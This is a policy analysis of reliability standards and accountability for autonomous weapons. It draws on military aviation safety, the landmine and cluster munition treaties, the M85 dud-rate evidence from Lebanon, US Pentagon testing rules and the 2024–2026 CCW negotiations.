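The Air Force's accident rate fell by about 98% between 1947 and 2006. The Air Force achieved this with secret aircraft, no outside regulator and little fear of lawsuits, so those obstacles do not make progress impossible. Engineers also corrected specific faults. In the mid-1990s engine failures caused many F-16 crashes, and an extensive improvement programme reduced them. Human error proved harder to remove. Between 1993 and 2002 it killed 244 people, compared with 18 killed by failures of engines and other systems.

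Progress can also reverse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* reports 54 Class A aviation accidents across the American armed forces in 2024, the most since 2018. According to PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*, the Apache helicopter's accident rate that year was about 4.5 times the rate four years earlier. The Pentagon set up a task force to examine the rise.

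We can learn little about wrongful attacks from these figures, because the Air Force defines a Class A mishap as a noncombat accident. A missile that flew perfectly and destroyed a school would not appear in the table. An unreliable F-16 mainly endangers its own pilots, whom the Air Force spends years training. The record shows that an armed force can make its machines much safer when it loses people and aircraft to their failures, but not that it would work as hard when the victims are strangers.

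Boards that review weapons before use are further evidence. In 1967 a rocket accidentally fired aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal started a fire that killed 134 sailors. The US Navy then created the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which examines weapons before they reach the fleet and can also examine their software. Like the submarine programme, the board was a response to the deaths of the Navy's own people.

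Militaries have been slower to respond to fratricides, often fixing a known fault only after it has killed someone. The Army and the Navy made changes after the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, but exercises had already revealed the Patriot's identification fault.

### Proposals for reporting and compensation

#### Sharing reports of incidents

Aviation's confidential reports and public investigations have inspired attempts to collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database was explicitly modelled on aviation, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). It and a similar database hold hundreds of cases, mostly from news and trade media, so they are likely to miss military failures that no journalist hears about, especially near misses.

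In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for weapons, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It would focus on the air and sea. If one country's drone fired on another's ship, the agreement should help them establish whether anyone had intended the attack. Its main purpose is to stop an accident from turning into a war, so it could succeed and still do little for civilians hit by a weapon on land.

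According to the same workshop report, states or companies would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, have a reason to share reports and be able to trust one another's reports. With weapons, a state has little to gain from telling a rival that its drone confuses buses with tanks, but it may have a good deal to gain from saying quickly that a launch was a mistake.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) includes standards for incident reports among the areas where rival states could cooperate. The idea was still at an early stage in 2026. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier research that had used real incidents to test proposed criteria for raising an international alarm. In October, *Physical AI* (2026) was still recommending common incident categories, compatible records and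 cross-border safety warnings for robots and other machines. No international system for reporting failures of autonomous weapons was known to be operating by late 2026.

#### Paying victims without proving fault

A no-fault scheme would pay victims regardless of who was to blame. A family would have to show that a weapon had killed a civilian, but not that it had malfunctioned, which is usually the hardest thing to prove.

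Human Rights Watch objects that strict liability "would merely produce compensation" and would neither condemn the wrong nor deter the next one. It is right about condemnation, but its doubt about deterrence is less convincing, since Asaro expects the same kind of liability to make carmakers more careful. The deterrent effect would depend on who pays and how much. If the money came out of the budget for buying the weapon, each mistake would make a safer model look cheaper, but a small payment from a general fund would not deter mistakes.

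The most practical option is to make the state that used the weapon pay, because it has money and a victim can usually identify it. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that state responsibility would be fairly easy to assign. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for "war torts", harm they cause to civilians in war even if nobody committed a crime. A 1972 treaty sets a precedent outside war by requiring a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault.

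No treaty had created such a scheme for autonomous weapons by late 2026, though states sometimes pay voluntarily. A judge in the *Koohi* case noted that the United States had paid the estates of Flight 655's passengers while taking care not to admit wrongdoing. Such payments help families, but the government decides whether to make them and need not publish what went wrong.

### Which transport methods carry over

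Design standards carry over best from transport, because an army can impose them through its contracts. It could adopt the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. For an autonomous gun, that might mean that no single false radar track or switch in the wrong position may cause it to fire at an aircraft. Armies would have to accept exceptions for weapons that defend against missiles, because failing to fire can also be catastrophic.

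Staged approval also carries over to weapons, since an army can supervise a weapon until its record is good, as Waymo did with its cars. In wartime, the army may be tempted to skip stages, just as manufacturers are tempted to skip inspections.

Grounding may even be easier for an army than for a civil regulator, because the army owns the whole fleet and does not have to consider an airline's lost revenue. After a V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the American armed forces stopped flying the type for three months. But switching off an air-defence battery during an attack could lead to more deaths than the fault would. Spare weapons of a different design would make it easier to withdraw the faulty ones.

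Independent investigation, open data and liability would need new institutions to work for weapons. The Air Force already separates safety investigations, which aim only to prevent another accident, from those that may lead to punishment. A state could go further and give investigators access to secret records, a duty to examine civilian deaths as well as lost aircraft, and a head who reports to the legislature instead of the defence ministry. The investigators could publish the cause of an accident after the army had repaired the fault. A compensation scheme could partly substitute for lawsuits. The state that owns the weapons would have to agree to each of these measures, and it might refuse because they would embarrass it more often than anyone else.

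## What happened when arms treaties relied on reliability standards?

States have twice debated whether to ban a weapon or require it to be more reliable, first with landmines and then with cluster munitions. As with autonomous weapons, nobody decides whom these weapons kill once someone has laid or fired them. Each time, some governments preferred a technical standard, but more than 100 countries chose a ban. The cluster bomblet that was supposed to prove a standard could work failed to explode about 1 per cent of the time in tests and about 10 per cent of the time in war.

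### Mines that destroy themselves

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and can do so decades after a war. In May 1996, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on new rules for mines, which relied largely on engineering. Mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have two safety devices, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. One device blows up the mine after a set time. If that fails, the other, called self-deactivation, disables the mine, for example through its battery running down.

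The protocol's technical annex sets two limits for scattered anti-personnel mines. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after a month, but no more than 10 to still work after four months. If 1,000 remain, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. Even then, a deminer cannot tell which 10 are live, and has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

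The limits apply to how a mine is "designed and constructed", and no inspectors check how it performs in the field. Armies may still lay mines by hand without either device if they fence, mark and guard the area. States could also delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had.

The protocol has these weaknesses, but its parties include the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the ban that followed. It has 107 parties in all, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

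### Why the Ottawa treaty banned mines outright

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, where any one state could have blocked it. They finished the text in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. The treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and requires members to clear mined land and destroy their stocks (Landmine Monitor, 2025). It makes no exception for self-destructing mines.

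Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty had three main objections to exempting mines designed to self-destruct or self-deactivate. First, even a mine that works perfectly cannot distinguish a soldier from a child during the weeks it is active. Second, they doubted that the devices would work as promised. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, still argues that mines "often fail to self-destruct or self-deactivate". Third, the exemption would have let rich countries keep their advanced mines while asking poorer ones to give up the only mines they could afford. The United States wanted exceptions for some of its own mines and for the defence of South Korea. It did not sign the treaty after the other governments refused.

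The doubt about the devices is the only objection based on malfunction, and better engineering could have resolved it. The objection that mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians would apply even if every mine switched itself off on time.

### The M85 bomblet

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, called bomblets or submunitions, over a wide area. Its dud rate is the share of bomblets that fail to explode. Even a low rate can leave many duds. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), by Norwegian People's Aid, an organisation that clears mines and bomblets, compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If both had a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 of the single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the cluster missiles would leave 47,500.

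Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet to reduce the high dud rates of older American types. As the artillery shell opens, its spin throws the bomblets outwards. A ribbon on each bomblet catches the air and unscrews a pin, which lets a slide carry the detonator into position. The bomblet is then armed and should explode when it hits the ground. The slide also lights a slow-burning fuse, which should set off the detonator about 15 seconds later if the impact does not.

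#### Claims and tests

Low dud rates in tests persuaded Norway, among others, to buy M85 bomblets, according to a later presentation by Norwegian People's Aid. The British defence ministry assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent when it used the M85 in Iraq in 2003. Other governments claimed less than 1 per cent, and the manufacturer put the rate of "hazardous" duds at 0.06 per cent.

Norway's policy was to accept a dud rate of no more than 1 per cent. In 2006 it fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets at a test range and found 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent. The rate was 0.92 per cent with a weaker propellant charge and 1.47 per cent with a stronger one, which made the shells spin faster and put more strain on the bomblets. The bomblets therefore met the limit with the weaker charge but not with the stronger one, a difference that an average would not show.

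The test range was flat, hard gravel, so nearly all the armed bomblets exploded on impact. The self-destruct device was needed only 35 times and worked 26 times. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38 per cent, with 130 duds instead of 104. Most of the duds had never armed, so neither the impact fuse nor the self-destruct device could set them off. The two also shared a detonator, so a faulty detonator disabled both.

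#### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, along with far larger numbers of older types. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) used the contaminated sites to measure how the M85 had performed. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research institute and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid.

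A dud rate needs two counts, one of the duds and one of the bomblets fired. For the duds, clearance teams searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres, and recorded where each one lay. Israel had not released the number of shells, so the researchers worked it out from empty casings and from a part at the back of each shell that falls off as it opens. Every shell of this type held 49 bomblets. The evidence allowed firm figures at three sites:

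| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together the three sites had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or nearly 11 per cent. At the rate in the Norwegian tests, they would have had about four.

King and colleagues left out shells that had failed to open properly, because they wanted to measure only how often the bomblets themselves failed. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left another 43 duds. Including them would raise the site's failure rate to 25 per cent, which better reflects what the villagers had to live with.

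#### The dispute over the figures

Some critics replied that nobody could calculate a dud rate without Israel's records of where it had fired and how many shells it had used. Counting the shell parts largely resolves this objection for the three sites, although if the count missed a shell, the true rate would be lower.

A more serious weakness is that deminers reported only places where they had found unexploded bomblets. If the true dud rate were 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds (0.99⁴⁹) and would never enter the sample. The researchers verified 19 places where M85s had fallen, studied six in detail and reached firm figures at three. Another clearance group estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site, but its search was quick and it expected to have missed some duds.

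This bias could make 10 per cent too high as an average for the war, and King and colleagues did not offer it as one. But the bias hardly makes the claimed 1 per cent plausible. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, only about one in 100,000 shells like the one at Bafliyah would leave six or more duds.

Those involved had conflicting interests. Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban, and the foreign ministry that paid for the study was leading the negotiations. But the findings embarrassed Norway's army, because this type of shell and a similar one made up 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition.

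The manufacturer counted only armed duds to get its figure of 0.06 per cent, assuming that unarmed ones were safe. Norwegian researchers tested this assumption by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes each to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally were armed, so the rate was around 5 per cent even when counting only armed duds.

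Supporters of the M85 were right that it left far fewer duds than the older American bomblets. Lebanon's mine action centre thought 25 per cent was a realistic dud rate for all the cluster munitions Israel had fired. If Israel had used more M85s and fewer of the older bomblets, deminers would probably have had less to clear. But a reputation for reliability can make soldiers less careful. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low dud rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care.

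### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

In February 2007 a group of governments met in Oslo to begin negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Some, including Britain, wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices, and others proposed a maximum dud rate, such as 1 per cent. King and colleagues published their study that December. Norwegian People's Aid believes the study played a key role in the campaign, though it is judging its own work. In May 2008, during the final talks in Dublin, Britain agreed to give up its M85 bomblets.

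The convention bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of most cluster munitions and contains no maximum dud rate. Instead, Article 2 exempts a weapon that has all of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
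- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing thousands of shells. The limit on their number also reduces the harm if the other features fail. At a dud rate of 10 per cent, a shell with 49 bomblets leaves about five duds, while one with two submunitions leaves one dud for every five shells. Both advantages matter because, as King and colleagues point out, live tests large enough to prove such advanced weapons reliable would be prohibitively expensive.

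The third condition is also directly relevant to autonomous weapons. Artillery shells such as Germany's SMArt 155 release two submunitions that search the ground below for an armoured vehicle and fire at it. The negotiators thus treated a narrow kind of automatic targeting as a protection for civilians, because it replaces bomblets that explode wherever they land. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions, lists "sensor-fuzed weapons" of this kind among the acceptable alternatives.

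Countries that stayed outside the convention later tried to agree on weaker rules in the CCW. A 2011 draft published by the United Nations would have exempted munitions that met criteria in a technical annex. The attempt failed, largely because many members of the convention thought the draft would make weapons they had banned acceptable again.

### The American 1 per cent rule

The United States did not join the convention but set its own standard. In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that from 2019 American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded after arming.

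The words "after arming" exclude bomblets that never arm. Only 9 of the 104 duds in the Norwegian tests were armed, so the M85 would have passed easily there, with a rate of about 0.1 per cent, but it would have failed in Lebanon. The American rule rightly covered the whole range of conditions in which forces expected to use a weapon, but tests on hard gravel could not show that a bomblet met that standard.

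The armed forces did not obtain enough replacements by the deadline. On 30 November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, cancelled it and let commanders approve the use of older munitions until enough safer ones were available, without setting a date for this. The Pentagon argued that giving up its stocks would leave a dangerous gap in a major war. A single official could set or remove the limit without asking any other country.

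Welch (2026), in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, told the US Senate that a separate law forbids the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Yet the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). President Joe Biden used a power to waive the restriction. Pentagon officials said that the shells had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* gives a realistic rate of 20 per cent or more for the bomblets reportedly inside the shells, based on years of clearing that type in Iraq and Lebanon.

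By late 2026 American policy had moved further from restriction. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual report, gives three signs of this. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States. That December the United States voted for the first time against a yearly UN resolution supporting the convention, and Russia was the only other country to vote against it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine.

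### How the bans have held

The bans removed many weapons. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and international transfers have almost ended, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and that no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining. The treaty is not the only reason for their restraint, because countries that never meant to use these weapons were probably more willing to join, but members can no longer use or export the weapons they have destroyed.

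Casualties have nevertheless risen:

| Weapon | People killed or injured in 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and other explosive remnants of war | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Cluster munitions | At least 314 | At least 1,063 |

The 2024 figures come from UN News (2025) and Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* (2025). The mine total for 2025 is the highest since 2020 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026), and the cluster munition total is the second-highest since the campaigners' records began (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026). Both series miss unreported casualties, and the mine figures include casualties from other unexploded ordnance.

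Most of the cluster munition casualties in 2025 would have happened even if every bomblet had worked, since attacks caused 946 of them and leftover duds caused 117. All the recorded attack casualties were in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A limit on duds does not protect people from bomblets that explode as designed, although duds from these attacks may continue to kill people for years.

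Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that five countries used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. None of them has joined the treaty that bans these weapons. The mine ban treaty has a worse record because one of its members, Ukraine, has used mines while fighting off Russia. Russia, which has not joined, has used them widely. Ukraine also told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow.

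#### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. It cited regional security, according to Arab News' *Cluster bombs kill, wound over 1,200 in Ukraine since 2022*. It also argued that "significant advancements" since 2008, including better self-destruct devices, had reduced the danger to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid rejects that argument and reissued the M85 study in response. It has found no newer bomblet that changes the study's main conclusions.

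Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. A speaker in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that they could leave because they were not at war. A member already in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

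With Lebanon joining, 162 countries were still bound by the treaty as of late November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The losses matter more than one would guess from that total, because the five countries that left are near Russia and were among the members with the strongest reasons to want mines. Governments in their position would probably also be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons, or quick to leave a treaty that banned them.

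Technical standards have not held up better than bans. The 1996 protocol kept the major powers as members by requiring much less of them, and the United States dropped its limit on duds before the deadline.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The gap between performance in tests and in combat could be smaller or larger for autonomous weapons than the tenfold gap for the M85 in Lebanon, and only records from combat would show which. It could be smaller because bomblets are small and light, so soft ground or a branch can stop them from exploding, and King and colleagues expect a wider gap for them than for other munitions. It could be larger because an enemy will try to fool a drone's recognition software, whereas nobody in Lebanon was trying to make the M85 fail.

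The M85's main fuse worked so well on gravel that the Norwegian tests hardly used the self-destruct device, which governments were relying on. A monitor meant to stop a drone at a boundary could likewise go untested if the drone never approaches the boundary during trials. Testers therefore have to make the main system fail on purpose, many times, to find out whether the backup works.

A limit on wrongful engagements would be much harder to enforce than a limit on duds. A dud stays where it fell, anyone with training can identify it, and shell parts nearby show how many bomblets there were. Governments still argued over the results. A destroyed target does not show whether the attack was wrongful, and the attacking army would hold most of the evidence about whom it meant to hit.

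Negotiators could follow the cluster munitions convention and set limits that inspectors can check on the weapon itself, such as the size of its warhead, the number of missiles it carries, or how long its fuel or battery lasts. A state could not remove these limits by changing the weapon's software.

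## What do present rules and negotiations require?

No treaty in force sets a reliability standard for autonomous weapons. Most states must check that a new weapon would be lawful, but each conducts its own review, usually in secret. The most detailed public rules on testing are American, and the Pentagon can rewrite them on its own. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument on these weapons, but they did not agree that it would be binding.

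### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain and France. The United States, Israel and India are not, but American policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

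Reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal or expected use, so a weapon does not fail the review merely because a soldier could misuse it. Reliability matters mainly to the question about aiming. In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, tells reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, but sets no minimum standard for either.

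Nobody outside the state checks the result of its weapons review, and Article 36 does not require the state to publish it. American carmakers also certify their own cars, but a regulator buys some of those cars and tests them.

An autonomous weapon is harder to review than a rifle. A soldier decides whom to shoot with a rifle, but reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to judge in advance how it will tell targets apart in places it has never been. They depend on test data for this, and the choice of test can determine whether the weapon passes. Shaya's radar network, for example, looked excellent when tested on familiar scenes and poor on new ones.

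A weapon that keeps learning in service may become one that nobody has reviewed. Freezing the software prevents this, but an army that retrains its drones every month must still decide whether each new version needs another review. Reviewing every version would mean 12 legal reviews a year, but if small changes are exempt, they can add up to software very different from the version the lawyers approved.

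### The American directive

A Department of Defense directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, since it defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human action and sets out how to get them approved. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore wrong to describe the directive as maintaining that a human operator has "always been in the loop".

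Its testing rules cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the armed forces buy it. The armed forces must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour. When engineers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work. The armed forces must also watch for battlefield changes that require new tests.

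The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for instructions. Designers must reduce both the chance and the consequences of failure, protect the weapon against tampering, and give operators clear ways to switch it on and off. Before the weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

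These are sensible engineering requirements, but none is numerical. The directive tells a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without stating any. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", but two officials could disagree about whether the same results do. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, gives aircraft makers a numerical limit for each severity of failure. The Pentagon could require a figure for each weapon. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, since a torpedo and a machine gun endanger different people.

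#### Senior approval and exemptions

Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

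Several kinds of weapon skip this step, though not the testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

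Missile defences need to react fast, and armed forces have decades of experience with them. But the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns all involved types of weapons that the directive exempts from senior approval. That requirement applies mainly to newer weapons, whose accident record is mostly unknown.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

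#### The overdue revision

The Pentagon last rewrote the directive in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 but gained no major new limits on developing the weapons, as Breaking Defense reported. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for a modest one in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version.

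The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which would help an approach that relies on testing. But a week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a hurried revision could shorten the tests and weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force.

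Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive steps against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Fewer testers and a new drone command

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed forces to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves the test plans of major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but it runs few tests itself. Under the directive, it also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons realistically and for collecting data on them once they are in service.

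In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons.

The order left the directive's testing rules unchanged, and the armed services still run their own tests. But it cut about half the people whose job is to tell a service when its tests are too easy. The Boeing 737 MAX, which an understaffed regulator approved, is a warning about such cuts. No public evidence shows that this cut has let a faulty weapon into service, but such evidence would be slow to appear, because a weapon can pass an easy test and work well for years before it is used in conditions the test left out.

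On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the American armed forces. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command would both buy and use weapons, so that troops and engineers could adapt them quickly. A memorandum of 30 November set its start date as 1 October 2027. The Pentagon wants new legislation for the command, but according to the memorandum Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission, as quoted by Vincent, includes speed, scale and cost but not safety or testing.

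Putting the drones under one military command could make them safer, because it could keep one record of failures for the whole force, send a correction to every drone, and withdraw a faulty type without waiting for several services to agree. Engineers who hear from operators every week will also find some faults sooner than they would through range tests.

The danger is that the same commander would want the weapon, buy it and decide whether it worked. The Navy's submarine safety programme keeps these roles separate. The directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would also bind the new command. But frequent updates make thorough retesting difficult because, strictly speaking, each new version of the software needs its own full set of trials. Relying on testing therefore requires more testers as updates become more frequent, and the Pentagon has cut independent testers.

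### Positions of China and Russia

China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon in a 2022 working paper for the CCW. The weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the target or situation, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

Two of those features, the inability to stop and the unexpected learning, are close to what people fear from a malfunction. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want, and adding a working stop command would be enough to exempt a weapon. China's paper proposes regulating other autonomous weapons rather than banning them, provided that humans can suspend them at any time.

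Russia wants no new prohibitions. Its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. The delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia has signed up to Article 36 reviews, but it publishes nothing comparable to the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell what tests it requires.

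### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulating the rest. Many states that want a treaty favour a similar structure.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it wants limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

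Under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, an army could not deploy a weapon until it had good evidence of what the weapon would do. Better tests could move a design from the banned group to the regulated one. The proposal would work as a moratorium on untested weapons and a licensing system for tested ones, so accepting it does not require choosing between a ban and better engineering.

Predictability differs from reliability, however. Suppose one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones about 1 time in 20 in every kind of terrain. A second drone does so 1 time in 1,000 in the desert, but nobody has tested it in a town. A commander who sends the second drone into a town cannot predict what it will do there. The first drone's errors are predictable, but frequent enough that the commander should judge it unfit for use near civilians. The ban on unpredictability would keep the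 second drone out of towns, while the limits on use and the existing law of war would have to deal with the first.

The word "sufficiently" can be read strictly or loosely. Nobody can fully explain why a trained neural network gives a particular answer, so a strict reading would ban almost every weapon that uses one to choose targets. A loose reading would only require an army to know the conditions in which the weapon works and roughly how often it fails. A treaty would need to specify which reading applies, or each state would choose the one that suited its own weapons.

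The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It would not cover a missile that attacks aircraft, even if the aircraft has a crew. Most of the accidents in the public record involved air defences and would therefore come under the ICRC's rules on use instead of its bans.

### The text negotiated at the CCW

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, worked on a CCW text from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft it took into its final year, contains a weaker version of the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. It prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The reference to humanitarian law lets a state argue that the clause adds nothing to its present duties. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and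 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, criticises the lack of a ban on weapons that attack people.

The draft covers most of the engineering methods, but nearly always with the word "should":

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft asks of states |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test and evaluate the weapons, including in realistic simulations |
| Limits on use | Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks |
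| Learning | Prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without a human |
| Deactivation | Make sure people can switch the weapon off in time, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation, or both |
| Software changes | Review changes that significantly affect how the weapon chooses or attacks targets |
| Incidents | Investigate and report internally on those that may have broken the law |

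The draft uses "must" for only one measure in the table, the duty to investigate incidents, although under another clause the measures "must be taken into account" in designing, developing and using the weapons. The draft also sets no failure rate for deactivation, unlike the CCW's 1996 rules on scattered mines.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in January 2026 some participants complained that the draft had lost earlier language on "predictability" and "reliability". Delegates were still arguing about similar terms on 2 September. According to a United Nations transcript, one said that a weapon needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, and asked for the word "realistic" to be restored before "simulations".

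The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any body of law other than humanitarian law.

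The adopted measures keep part of the idea. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said they rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requires some idea of how often the weapon fails, but a state can dispute an implied requirement more easily than a written one. The loss of "design and development" may matter as much, because engineers have to build in fault tolerance long before a commander decides how to use the weapon.

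### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block such rules.

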